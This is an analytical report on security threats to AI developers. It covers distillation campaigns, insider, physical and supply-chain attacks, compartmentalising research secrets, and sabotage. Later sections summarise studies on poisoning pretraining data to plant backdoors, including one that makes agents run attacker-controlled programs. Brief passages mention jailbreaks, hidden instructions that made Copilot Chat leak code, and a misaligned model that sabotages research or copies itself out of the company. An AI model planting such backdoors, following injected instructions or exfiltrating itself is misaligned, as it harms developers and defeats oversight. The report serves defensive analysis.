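American developers made detailed accusations before the government did. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach.

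MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic linked another campaign to Moonshot because details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Google's example was much smaller, an attack that Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says involved 100,000 queries to Gemini.

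In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, but did not say that it had ordered it.

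The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. MiniMax allegedly tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

The companies allegedly spread their requests across several routes, including cloud providers, services that offer access to many models, and resellers known as "transfer stations". If a developer blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of programmers to save money.

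The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development. But the number of requests doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from the answers, since a company could send millions of requests and still do most of the work itself.

The advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. At least some of the list must be wrong or refer to later training. This is a reason for caution about the details, but it doesn't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had made separately.

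Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

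### Is distillation theft?

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the day after the advisory appeared. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique that companies worldwide use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused the US of double standards, said the claims had no legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

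Both sides accept distillation as a technique. The American agencies call it legitimate and useful, and Anthropic says that developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over whether a company may distil a competitor's model without permission. The American side objects to false accounts, hidden identities and breaches of terms of use.

The ministry's strongest example is that some American companies have openly distilled Chinese models. But distilling open models that their makers had offered to companies worldwide is different from using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach a service that isn't available in China. Still, breaking a company's terms isn't automatically theft, and although the advisory calls the activity "malicious", that doesn't settle whether it is illegal.

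Some reports have blurred this distinction. The Washington Examiner wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks, but the part of the White House memo that Lawfare quotes describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The distillers used the companies' products in forbidden ways, and nothing in that passage suggests that they broke into the systems that store the weights.

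### A poor fit for the attacker tiers

RAND's scores for distillation reach only 3, even for OC5, which looks too low if they describe an attacker's chance of collecting useful training data. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research from May 2026 that found resellers called transfer stations openly selling access to Claude on shopping and messaging sites. Getting past a regional restriction may therefore take no more skill than buying something online.

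The cost isn't prohibitive either. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would come to 32 billion tokens. At RAND's 2024 running cost of half a cent per thousand tokens, these would cost $160,000. Even at five times that rate, the total would be $800,000, within the OC3 budget. (The average length is a guess, and long programming tasks could use far more.)

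The scores make more sense if success means producing a close equivalent of the original model. That takes chips, data and skilled AI researchers, which the OC tiers don't measure. A well-equipped AI company with no hackers might do much better at distillation than an intelligence agency with a thousand hackers. A developer assessing this risk needs to consider its competitors' training resources as well as their OC tier.

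The usual defences of encryption, isolated storage and limits on data leaving the weight store also do not prevent distillation, because they protect the file, while the distiller collects answers that the developer sends out deliberately. SL3 limits how many questions a user can ask with the same credentials, but an attacker with 24,000 accounts can easily get around this. RAND points out that an attacker who steals an employee's credentials might even be able to reset those limits.

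The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for unusual patterns of use, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also suggest that companies share information, because a campaign spread over several services may look harmless to each company. In April the White House promised to help with this, but Lawfare found its planned measures underwhelming.

The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. Honest customers may then get worse answers without knowing why. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90 percent of the distillers but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 21,600 distillers and almost 100,000 genuine customers. More than four-fifths of the altered answers could then go to the wrong people, unless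 the developer checked the accounts more carefully first. (These numbers are invented too, apart from the 24,000.) Distillers also test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

Keeping a model private is the only complete protection against distillation, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. Few companies can do this with their main products, but they can delay a new model's release or keep it for internal research. A rival that wants such a model has to get inside the company, and the model's weights become a more attractive target than those of a model that anyone can already imitate.

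## Attacks through people, premises and suppliers

The other 18 attack vectors on RAND's 2024 list exploit employees, buildings, suppliers and unusual routes into data and networks. Most are beyond weak attackers. An amateur scores above 1 on only one of the 18 and a lone professional on three, compared with 11 for OC3 attackers, 17 for OC4 and all 18 for OC5.

| Category | Attack vector | What the attacker needs | First tier to score above 1 |
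|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | A willing or deceived employee | OC3 |
| | Extortion | A threat the employee believes | OC3 |
| | Candidate placement | A trained agent whom the company hires | OC4 |
| | Organisational leverage | Financial or legal power over the company | OC4 |
| | Organisationally approved access | The consent of some executives | OC3 or lower |
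| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | A way into the room | OC3 or lower |
| | Malicious portable devices | A cheap device and someone to plug it in | OC3 or lower |
| | Devices in other locations | Time alone with a laptop or phone | OC3 or lower |
| | Evasion of physical access controls | Flaws in digital locks, alarms or cameras | OC4 |
| | Penetration of hardware security | The device itself and specialist equipment | OC4 |
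| | Armed break-in | Trained people who will use force | OC4 |
| | Military takeover | An army | OC5 |
| Data and networks | Access to isolated networks | Something to carry data across the gap | OC3 or lower |
| | Side channels | Sensors close to the machine | OC4 |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | A microphone or a tapped line | OC3 or lower |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | A way into a supplier's product | OC3 or lower |
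| | Outside code | A way into software the company reuses | OC3 or lower |
| | Vendors with access | A way into a contractor's systems | OC3 or lower |

### Recruiting, threatening and planting employees

To recruit an employee, an attacker has to find someone with useful access and a reason to cooperate. The reason may be money, which the FBI agent Robert Hanssen claimed was why he spied, or politics. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade because she opposed American policy in Central America.

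RAND argues that recruitment is easier and safer than most people think, because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might believe they are helping a campaign to slow it down. Another might accept payment to try out a "demo product" without realising it is a bribe. If the employee reports the approach, the report leads to the invented organisation rather than the real one.

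Even a minor criminal can extort an employee by finding out where they live and threatening them. A recruiter can also create the grounds for a threat, for example by persuading an employee to copy one harmless-looking file and then threatening to report them for it. States can make much more severe threats. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families.

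The jump in the bribery and extortion scores between OC2 and OC3 has little to do with money. One simple tactic RAND describes is having a local criminal offer an employee $1,000, which even an OC1 attacker could afford. But a lone hacker with a few weeks to spend has little chance of finding the right employee. The OC3 score also covers disgruntled employees, who don't need to be recruited.

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for their 2026 study rated human intelligence as highly feasible for every tier. Their ratings concerned research secrets, which an employee can give away in conversation.

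Planting an agent takes longer, because a state has to train someone to be a strong candidate for sensitive jobs and then wait for the target to hire them. Many companies want similar qualifications, so the state can begin training before it has chosen a target and reuse the same people. This probably explains why an OC4 operation still scores 3 even though it lasts only a year.

An attacker can also put pressure on the company itself. For example, an investor might propose a partnership that requires the developer to use the partner's software, and the developer may never realise that this gives someone else access. SL4 therefore includes vetting investors. If some executives knowingly approve the access, most internal defences are useless because those executives can order staff to switch off the defences.

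Developers can make recruitment harder by reducing the number of people with access and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Suppose each authorised employee independently has a 2 percent chance (an invented figure) of cooperating with an attacker. The table shows the chance that the attacker could find enough willing people.

| Authorised employees | One person can act alone | Two people must approve |
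|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |

RAND includes both measures in SL3, along with a programme for detecting insider threats. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity.

### What an insider saves an attacker

An outsider who wants to steal weights may have to find a software flaw, steal a password, get through the network to the right server and copy a huge file without anyone noticing. An employee who works with the weights already has a password and knows where the copies are. It is also normal for them to be on the server, so monitoring tools that detect unfamiliar users are unlikely to flag them.

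Physical access can help an attacker most at the last step, getting the weights out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models a remote attacker who has already broken into a server and can read the unencrypted weights. Because this attacker can't plug in a USB drive, they have to send the weights out over the network, hidden in the model's answers to fake customer accounts, and slowly enough to avoid detection.

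Suppose the attacker can hide one megabyte per second in normal traffic. A two-terabyte model would take 23 days to copy. An insider standing at the machine with a drive that writes one gigabyte per second would need about 33 minutes. (Both speeds are invented.)

This advantage depends on the employee's job. Someone who can only send questions to the model through a restricted program still has to defeat that program, and a receptionist may have no access to the weights. Both can help outside attackers by letting someone into the building or describing how the security works.

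### Getting to the machines

The simplest physical attacks need a plausible excuse more than technical skill. At the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keyloggers, which record what people type, to try to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Encrypting the computers would not have stopped them, because a keylogger records the password as a legitimate user types it.

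Physical attacks carry a higher risk of arrest than hacking from abroad, but an organisation can shift most of that risk to local criminals by hiring them anonymously. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 US data breaches, almost 12 percent of which involved some physical element.

An attacker can infect a computer without reaching it by leaving a malicious device for someone else to plug in. In 2008 a USB device from a car park on a base in the Middle East infected US Defense Department computers with a program called Agent.btz, which led to the creation of US Cyber Command. A rule against unknown devices helps, but configuring computers to reject them is more reliable.

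If the office is too secure, attackers can target an employee's laptop at home, in a hotel room or at an airport. States have an advantage at airports, where they can inspect devices under their own laws. News outlets reported suspicions that someone copied the contents of the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, during an official trip to China in late 2007. Keeping weights off portable devices limits the damage, although a laptop may still contain passwords.

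RAND's examples of the more forceful methods don't fit the scores well. Armed break-ins score 1 for OC3, but in the only example, apparently ordinary criminals overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. Evasion of physical access controls also scores 1 for OC3, although a group of activists got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras.

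The likely explanation is that the scores describe progress towards the weights. The Chicago robbers could sell any server they carried out, but someone who wants a model has to find the right machines and decrypt them. The activists watched video but didn't use it to enter a building. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that only states will try these methods.

Military takeover is the extreme case. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the country's own soldiers broke into data centres nationwide and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. A developer that considers only foreign governments may therefore underestimate this risk, and private security guards can't do much against soldiers.

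To counter the other methods, SL3 requires locked or guarded data centres and regular searches for intruders and unauthorised devices. SL4 bans devices near the weights, and SL5 allows nobody to enter without supervision.

### Isolated networks, stray signals and microphones

Some organisations protect sensitive computers by disconnecting them from the internet, but people still need to move files in and out. An attacker can infect an ordinary computer and wait for someone to carry the infection across on a USB stick. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that had worked this way over 15 years, and suspected states of being behind all of them. Attackers can also disrupt an important service so that staff hurrying to repair it connect outside equipment to the isolated network.

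Researchers have also sent data out of isolated computers by using the internal speakers to produce ultrasound, or by turning a cable inside the machine into a radio transmitter. Such channels tend to be slow. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 bits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to transmit, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about a quarter of a second.

Many experts told RAND that an attacker could not steal a whole model through side channels such as a machine's sounds, power use or radio signals, but an attacker could steal the key that decrypts the model. The CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine.

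The equipment for side-channel attacks has become much cheaper. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment, which is within an OC2 attacker's budget. Yet side channels score 1 for every tier below OC4. This is probably partly because researchers choose the computer they test and where to put the antenna, whereas an attacker has to get close to one particular machine in a guarded building full of similar ones.

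Eavesdropping on conversations takes less expertise. By 1947 the Soviet Union could listen to conversations from 1,600 feet away by bouncing a beam off a surface that vibrated with the sound, and hobbyists can now build a crude laser microphone for a few dollars. Bugs inside a room can go undetected for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a carved wooden seal that the Soviet Union gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945, with a listening device inside that the Americans didn't find until 1952.

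Encrypting network traffic prevents most wiretaps from revealing anything useful. SL4 adds protection against eavesdropping and the simplest side-channel attacks, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the weight store. SL5 adds random noise and delays to hide the signals that remain.

### Why experts agreed about insiders

The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk that deserved a lot of effort, but this agreement did not extend to individual human intelligence vectors, such as planting a job candidate.

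An expert can worry about insiders without having a view on how spy agencies recruit people. One may think of bribery and another of an engineer leaving for a competitor, but both will want to restrict access to the weights. Mistakes by honest employees, which RAND says account for a large portion of insider risk, lead to much the same conclusion. Every large company has had employees who broke the rules, so the experts had personal experience to draw on.

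Few of them are likely to have had similar experience with attacks that target tamper-resistant chips or exploit radio emissions. Academics seldom study some of these methods, only a few organisations use them, and a successful operation may never become known. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the attacks don't work.

### Suppliers

A developer's security also depends on companies it doesn't control. An attacker can break into whichever supplier has the weakest defences, and that one breach may give the attacker access to hundreds of the supplier's customers.

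Software services are a target because employees use them for messages, documents and logins. In 2022 the Lapsus$ group broke into the login company Okta through one of its contractors, which gave the group potential access to 366 Okta customers. In the SolarWinds breach, attackers hid malicious code in a product that Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon used. AI developers are exposed in the same way. In October 2026 a security company reported that it had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

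Attackers can break into a company's network through a supplier whose product has nothing to do with computing. The intruders who exposed the financial information of 110 million Target customers got into the retailer's network through its heating and air-conditioning system.

Attackers can also hide malicious code in software that programmers download and reuse. In 2018 someone added cryptocurrency-stealing code to a popular free software package, and users downloaded it 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed. Developers can keep an inventory of outside code and allow only approved packages near the weights, but this slows researchers down.

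Cloud and data-centre operators are suppliers too. A small developer usually gains from renting their machines, which come with guarded buildings and modern security tools that it could not afford alone. But the operator's employees can reach the hardware, and an attacker can bribe or deceive them just as easily as the developer's own staff. A failure at the operator can also expose many customers at once. In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook, for example, intruders used a stolen key to forge login tokens for dozens of organisations. Confidential computing reduces the need to trust the operator by keeping the weights encrypted in memory while the machine uses them, so the operator's staff can't simply read them.

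Contractors may hold data or passwords of their own. A Chinese group used a subcontractor's login to enter the network of the US Office of Personnel Management, where it accessed tens of millions of records from background checks on government staff.

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought hardware would be much harder than software for OC1 and OC2 to tamper with, because an attacker needs physical access or connections to a manufacturer. States can intercept equipment on its way to the customer. According to press reports from 2015, the US National Security Agency intercepted network devices bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, added malicious software and sent them on to the company, which had no obvious reason to suspect the delivery.

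Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, shows how far a state can go in combining these routes. According to press reports that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies and attacked five vendors to get one mechanic with a USB device into the Natanz plant. The attack succeeded even though the plant was isolated from the internet. Few companies check their suppliers carefully enough to uncover such a plan.

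SL2 requires a review of suppliers' security, and SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer. At SL5, software and hardware may come only from the developer or an extremely reliable source. This would be very hard to achieve for advanced chips, which few companies can make.

### Leaks and thefts at AI developers

The known cases at AI developers required much less capacity than these state operations.

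In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and within weeks a copy was circulating online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on a public website, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. Both leaks seem to have come from people outside the companies who had permission to hold the weights. To leak them, these people only had to upload a file, which took no hacking skill and almost no money.

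These people don't fit the OC tiers neatly. They had the access of an OC3 insider but could have been OC1 amateurs in every other respect. They weren't employees, so a programme that watches the developer's own staff would have missed them. Once a company has sent out a file, that file's security depends on the least careful recipient. The most effective defence is to let outsiders use the model on the developer's servers without giving them the weights.

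Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Over the same period, while still a Google employee, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and later founded another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

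In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (ChinaTechNews, *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case*, 2026). The conviction for stealing trade secrets stands, and Ding is appealing against it (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

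The ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for almost a year. Ding needed only his normal employee access and a cloud account, which makes this a typical OC3 insider case with an OC1 budget. He took an average of about 40 pages a week, which would be easy to miss among an engineer's other files. If the pages were plain text, they would all fit in about six megabytes. A two-terabyte model would be more than 300,000 times larger, so a limit on outgoing data that protects weights well would not have stopped him.

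In October 2026, two months after the partial acquittal, the US government sanctioned Ding's company, along with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's funds and affiliates. The law behind the sanctions covers people who benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets as well as those who carry it out, so the sanctions don't show that the Chinese government was involved.

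A more recent case, at OpenAI, is still before the courts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which relays a Justice Department press release, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about September 30, 2026. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. The device's contents were encrypted. Prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer planted it, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identity card.

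The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The charge concerns the interception of conversations, not work for a foreign government.

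If the allegations are true, the operation needed a building pass, a recorder and a few minutes alone in a room. The engineer already had access to the building but, according to prosecutors, no authority to enter that room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) quotes a description of the device as "sophisticated", which may mean that building or buying it took some skill, but the operation still seems well within OC3. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. A microphone in a meeting room would be a poor way to steal them, but it could pick up research plans or details of the company's security. The routine device searches that SL3 requires are meant to find hidden recorders like this one.

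### State espionage and the companies' response

In November 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that hostile states were spying on the biggest technology companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report's main findings, some of which are easier to check than others.

Some of the companies' countermeasures are public. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed as its global head of corporate security Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

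Unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans told the newspaper that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". They also said Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, employees from other departments reportedly can't enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

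Anthropic gave the most direct evidence of attempted infiltration in a filing with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing. It wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they joined. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk in such filings, but Anthropic described the false applications as something that had already happened. It didn't say in the filing who the applicants worked for, and some may have wanted only a salary.

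The chief executive of the company Strider said that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. This may be true, but Strider sells intelligence about state threats, so it profits when companies believe the claim.

None of this public evidence proves that a government has used an insider to steal from a leading AI developer. The judge in Ding's case found the link to the Chinese government unproven, and the charge against the OpenAI engineer doesn't allege one. This is only slightly reassuring, because the people whom companies and prosecutors catch are likely to be the careless ones. Ding put the stolen files in an account under his own name and told investors that he could copy Google's technology, mistakes that a trained agent would be unlikely to make.

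## Threats to research secrets and to the integrity of training

RAND designed its 2024 list of attack vectors around thieves who want to copy the model weights, a very large file. An attacker may instead want to steal a research idea or sabotage a model that a rival is training, and either aim changes which attacks matter most.

### Fewer ways to hack, more ways to watch and listen

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sorted their 44 vectors for research secrets into the same nine categories as the 38 for model weights, but the two sets are distributed very differently across those categories.

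| Category | Vectors for weights (2024) | Vectors for research secrets (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing security | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| Access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 38 | 44 |

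The number of vectors falls from 15 to 10 in the first four rows, which cover ordinary hacking, and rises from 18 to 29 in the last four, which involve people, premises, suppliers and unusual routes into data.

The eight vectors that lost their own entry are zero-days at scale, password guessing, intentional backdoors, flaws in the access control code, less secure ways to log in, tampered machine learning components, distillation and organisationally approved access. Leaving out distillation makes sense, because it copies a model's abilities without revealing much about how the developer produced them. The other seven can all expose research secrets, so their omission doesn't mean that hacking is less of a threat to those secrets. For example, a state with a large stock of zero-days could use them on a researcher's laptop as well as on a weight server. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect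 developers to protect their weights first and add further measures for research secrets, so a developer who follows both studies still needs defences against all eight.

Some of the growth, as mentioned earlier, comes from splitting old vectors. The 2024 entry for eavesdropping already covered hidden microphones and cameras, but the 2026 list has separate entries for surveillance from inside a building, from outside it, through reflections and through hacked devices. The six vectors that the study marks as new are more informative than the change in the total:

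- **Former employees** carry knowledge in their heads and may not realise that it is secret. The study's example is the indictment of Linwei Ding, which illustrates this poorly because he copied Google's files while he still worked there.
- **Elicitation** means drawing out information in what seems to be a friendly technical conversation, for example at a conference dinner.
- **External surveillance** is watching or listening from outside. In 1980, American drug agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in a flat across the street.
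- **Internal surveillance** relies on devices hidden inside a building. In 2004, Australian agents posing as aid workers reportedly bugged East Timor's cabinet room during negotiations over oil.
- **Shoulder surfing** can be quick. About half of the attempts in the 2016 experiments described earlier took less than 15 minutes.
- **Staged data poisoning** means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place when it meets a particular phrase, date or situation.

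The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering, former employees and tampered outside software. These attacks depend on the victim's lapses more than on the attacker's skill. Research secrets create more chances for such lapses because they are in chat messages, slides, notebooks and home offices as well as on guarded servers. The scores for each tier are unpublished, so readers can't tell how much better a state would do than an amateur.

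### Why file size protects weights but not ideas

If outgoing data were limited to 1,000 bits per second, a two-terabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, but a 3,000-character page explaining a new training method would take 24 seconds. An employee could also memorise the page, so the limit is almost useless for protecting research secrets.

A complete training pipeline is much harder to steal than a single trick for tuning a model, because it is larger. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their workshop participants said that the attention mechanism behind modern language models, one of the most important ideas in the field, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

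How well a developer can keep a secret depends partly on its size. A secret is also harder to keep if many engineers need it for their work, or if it exists in several forms, such as code, a design document and a researcher's memory. Outsiders can sometimes work out an idea from the finished product, in which case guarding the documents achieves little. The value of a secret depends on how soon someone else will discover it, which may be within weeks.

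A thief could gain a lot from stealing research secrets. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms meant that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose secret methods put it eight months ahead of a rival needs only half as much computing power to reach the same result.

### Dividing up what people know

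Developers can't physically lock up ideas, so their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge into separate groups and giving people access only to what they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, with increasingly strict compartmentalisation to match the five attacker tiers.

They illustrate this with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the recipe responds to different mixtures of training data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. An attacker who breaks into any of those employees' accounts can get it.

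At ISL2, the head of the training team gives Chen a summary of the part she needs, but only custom and good judgement keep the head from sharing more. At ISL3, each compartment has a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software records every transfer between compartments. At ISL4, each compartment also has its own encryption keys, two people must approve the transfer, and Chen's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked.

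At ISL5, the two teams work in separate shielded facilities, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team. Two researchers prepare her summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on a removable device.

Dividing secrets into compartments, each known to a separate group of staff, limits how much a company loses but doesn't make it less likely to lose something. Suppose 200 employees know all of a company's secrets and each independently has a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of leaking what they know. The chance that everything leaks is about 87 percent. If the company splits the secrets and the staff into four equal compartments, the chance that at least one compartment leaks is still 87 percent, but the chance that all four leak falls to about 2 percent.

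They are also less useful for an idea that fits in a sentence, because nobody can split it further and the company can only reduce the number of people who know it. Restricting ideas this way is awkward in AI research, where people often make progress by combining ideas from several areas. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth the damage to productivity, though neither side denied that the damage would be large.

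AI coding assistants can expose secrets that access controls are meant to protect. An assistant with access to all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who has no permission to see it. In 2025, researchers showed that attackers could use hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and passwords from private projects.

### A threat model that includes sabotage

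Many defences against theft do not stop sabotage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) extends the threat model to include sabotage. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft treats OC5 operations as the main threat and aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It covers the most capable models, the research and software behind them, the data that goes into them and the answers they produce. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a developer close to automating its own AI research. A rival government might want to steal a system capable of this, but might also settle for preventing anyone else from having it.

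The draft also counts some AI models as insiders. A model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, or if an attacker has compromised it. The draft doesn't yet include measures designed specifically for these threats.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found similar concern about states among more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. These experts gave the highest importance score to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Because the item combines theft and sabotage, its score doesn't show how worried they were about sabotage alone. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but this recommendation is for governments and has less to do with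 those services.

None of these studies gives tier-by-tier scores for sabotage. RAND left training data poisoning out of its 2024 list, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focused on confidentiality, and the SL5 draft considers only the top tier. The tiers in the following table are therefore inferences from the access and resources each attack requires.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Lowest plausible tier |
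|---|---|---|
| Poisoning public training data | Text on websites that the developer collects | OC2 |
| Planting a hidden behaviour late in training | Access to private training data or the training process | OC3, as an insider |
| Altering training code | A dishonest engineer or a compromised software package | OC3 |
| Compromising firmware or chips | Access to a manufacturer or to deliveries | OC4 |
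| Damaging a data centre | Explosives, intruders, or control of its power or cooling | OC3 for one site, OC4 or OC5 for several |

### Poisoned training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from text that the developer collects largely from public websites. An attacker who controls some of this text can try to plant a backdoor in the model. (In this context, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger.)

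Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added to the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

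Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. In this experiment, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the text for the smallest models. At that percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents for the largest models, but 250 were enough. Larger training sets may therefore give developers much less protection than they expected.

However, gibberish is more of a nuisance than a serious threat. Souly and colleagues chose it because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into a product. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

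Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test the later stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a more dangerous backdoor. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of text, of which 0.1 percent was poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program that the attacker controls.

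The table shows how often the finished agents produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text from the victim's request | Trigger is a rare string that the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The attack's 92.7 percent success rate is for 32 attempts, so a single attempt is less reliable than that figure suggests. If every request were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to produce it. But a popular agent handles far more than 32 requests, and the attacker may need to succeed only once.

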